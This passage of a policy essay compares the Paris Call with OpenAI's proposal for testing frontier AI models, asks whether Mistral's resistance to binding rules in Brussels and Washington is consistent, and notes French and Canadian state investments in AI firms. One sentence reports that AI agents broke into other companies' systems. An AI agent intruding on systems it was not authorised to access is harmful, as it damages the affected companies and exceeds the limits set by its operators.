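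The two camps also overlap more than their rhetoric suggests. The Paris Call relies on the international network of testing institutes, and OpenAI's September proposal would use such institutes too. They differ mainly over whether CAISI should lead the work or be one institute among several. Both plans might use the same test for biological weapons, but the lead institute could decide which tests come first and how good a result has to be.

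### Is Mistral inconsistent?

Mistral's critics can fairly say that it has resisted binding rules on models from Brussels as well as from Washington. In 2023 it argued that the European law's rules on models would hurt companies still trying to catch up, and it made much the same complaint about Amodei's plan in September 2026. This suggests that American control is not its only concern.

Mistral's defence is that it objects to who decides and to what compliance costs. Its record supports the claim about costs. In 2023, when it had few staff and little revenue, it fought the duties. In 2025 it asked for more time, then took the simplest route to compliance. In 2026 it signed a declaration that costs it almost nothing. These choices are consistent with having less money than its competitors, whatever the regulator's nationality.

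There is less evidence that it matters who decides the rules. Mistral accepted detailed safety duties after a European process in which it could take part, and it has accepted no comparable American ones. But no American law of that kind covers it yet, so it has never had to choose between two equally expensive regimes. It would be a better test if a US standards body offered to accept the evaluations that Mistral already does under the EU code, which would remove most of the extra cost. If Mistral still objected, control would have to be the reason.

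Mistral's position has also changed. In 2023 Mensch did not want the law to regulate models. Three years later, his company has committed to outside evaluation of its models, in the EU code and again in Paris. In the meantime, AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and a company may reasonably change its mind after that. The commitments would be more convincing if Mistral published its evaluations before a regulator demanded them.

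European governments seem less opposed to frontier rules than developers are. Merz and von der Leyen have asked for mandatory tests, and the EU has kept its duties for general-purpose models in a year when it postponed much else. France has been more cautious. It fought binding model rules in 2023, did not sign the September appeal at its launch, and then organised a voluntary text.

France also has a financial interest in the outcome because its state investment bank has invested in Mistral. Global News reports that Canada similarly announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before both signed the Paris Call. If companies should not write the tests for their own models, governments that invest in those companies need independent testers too.
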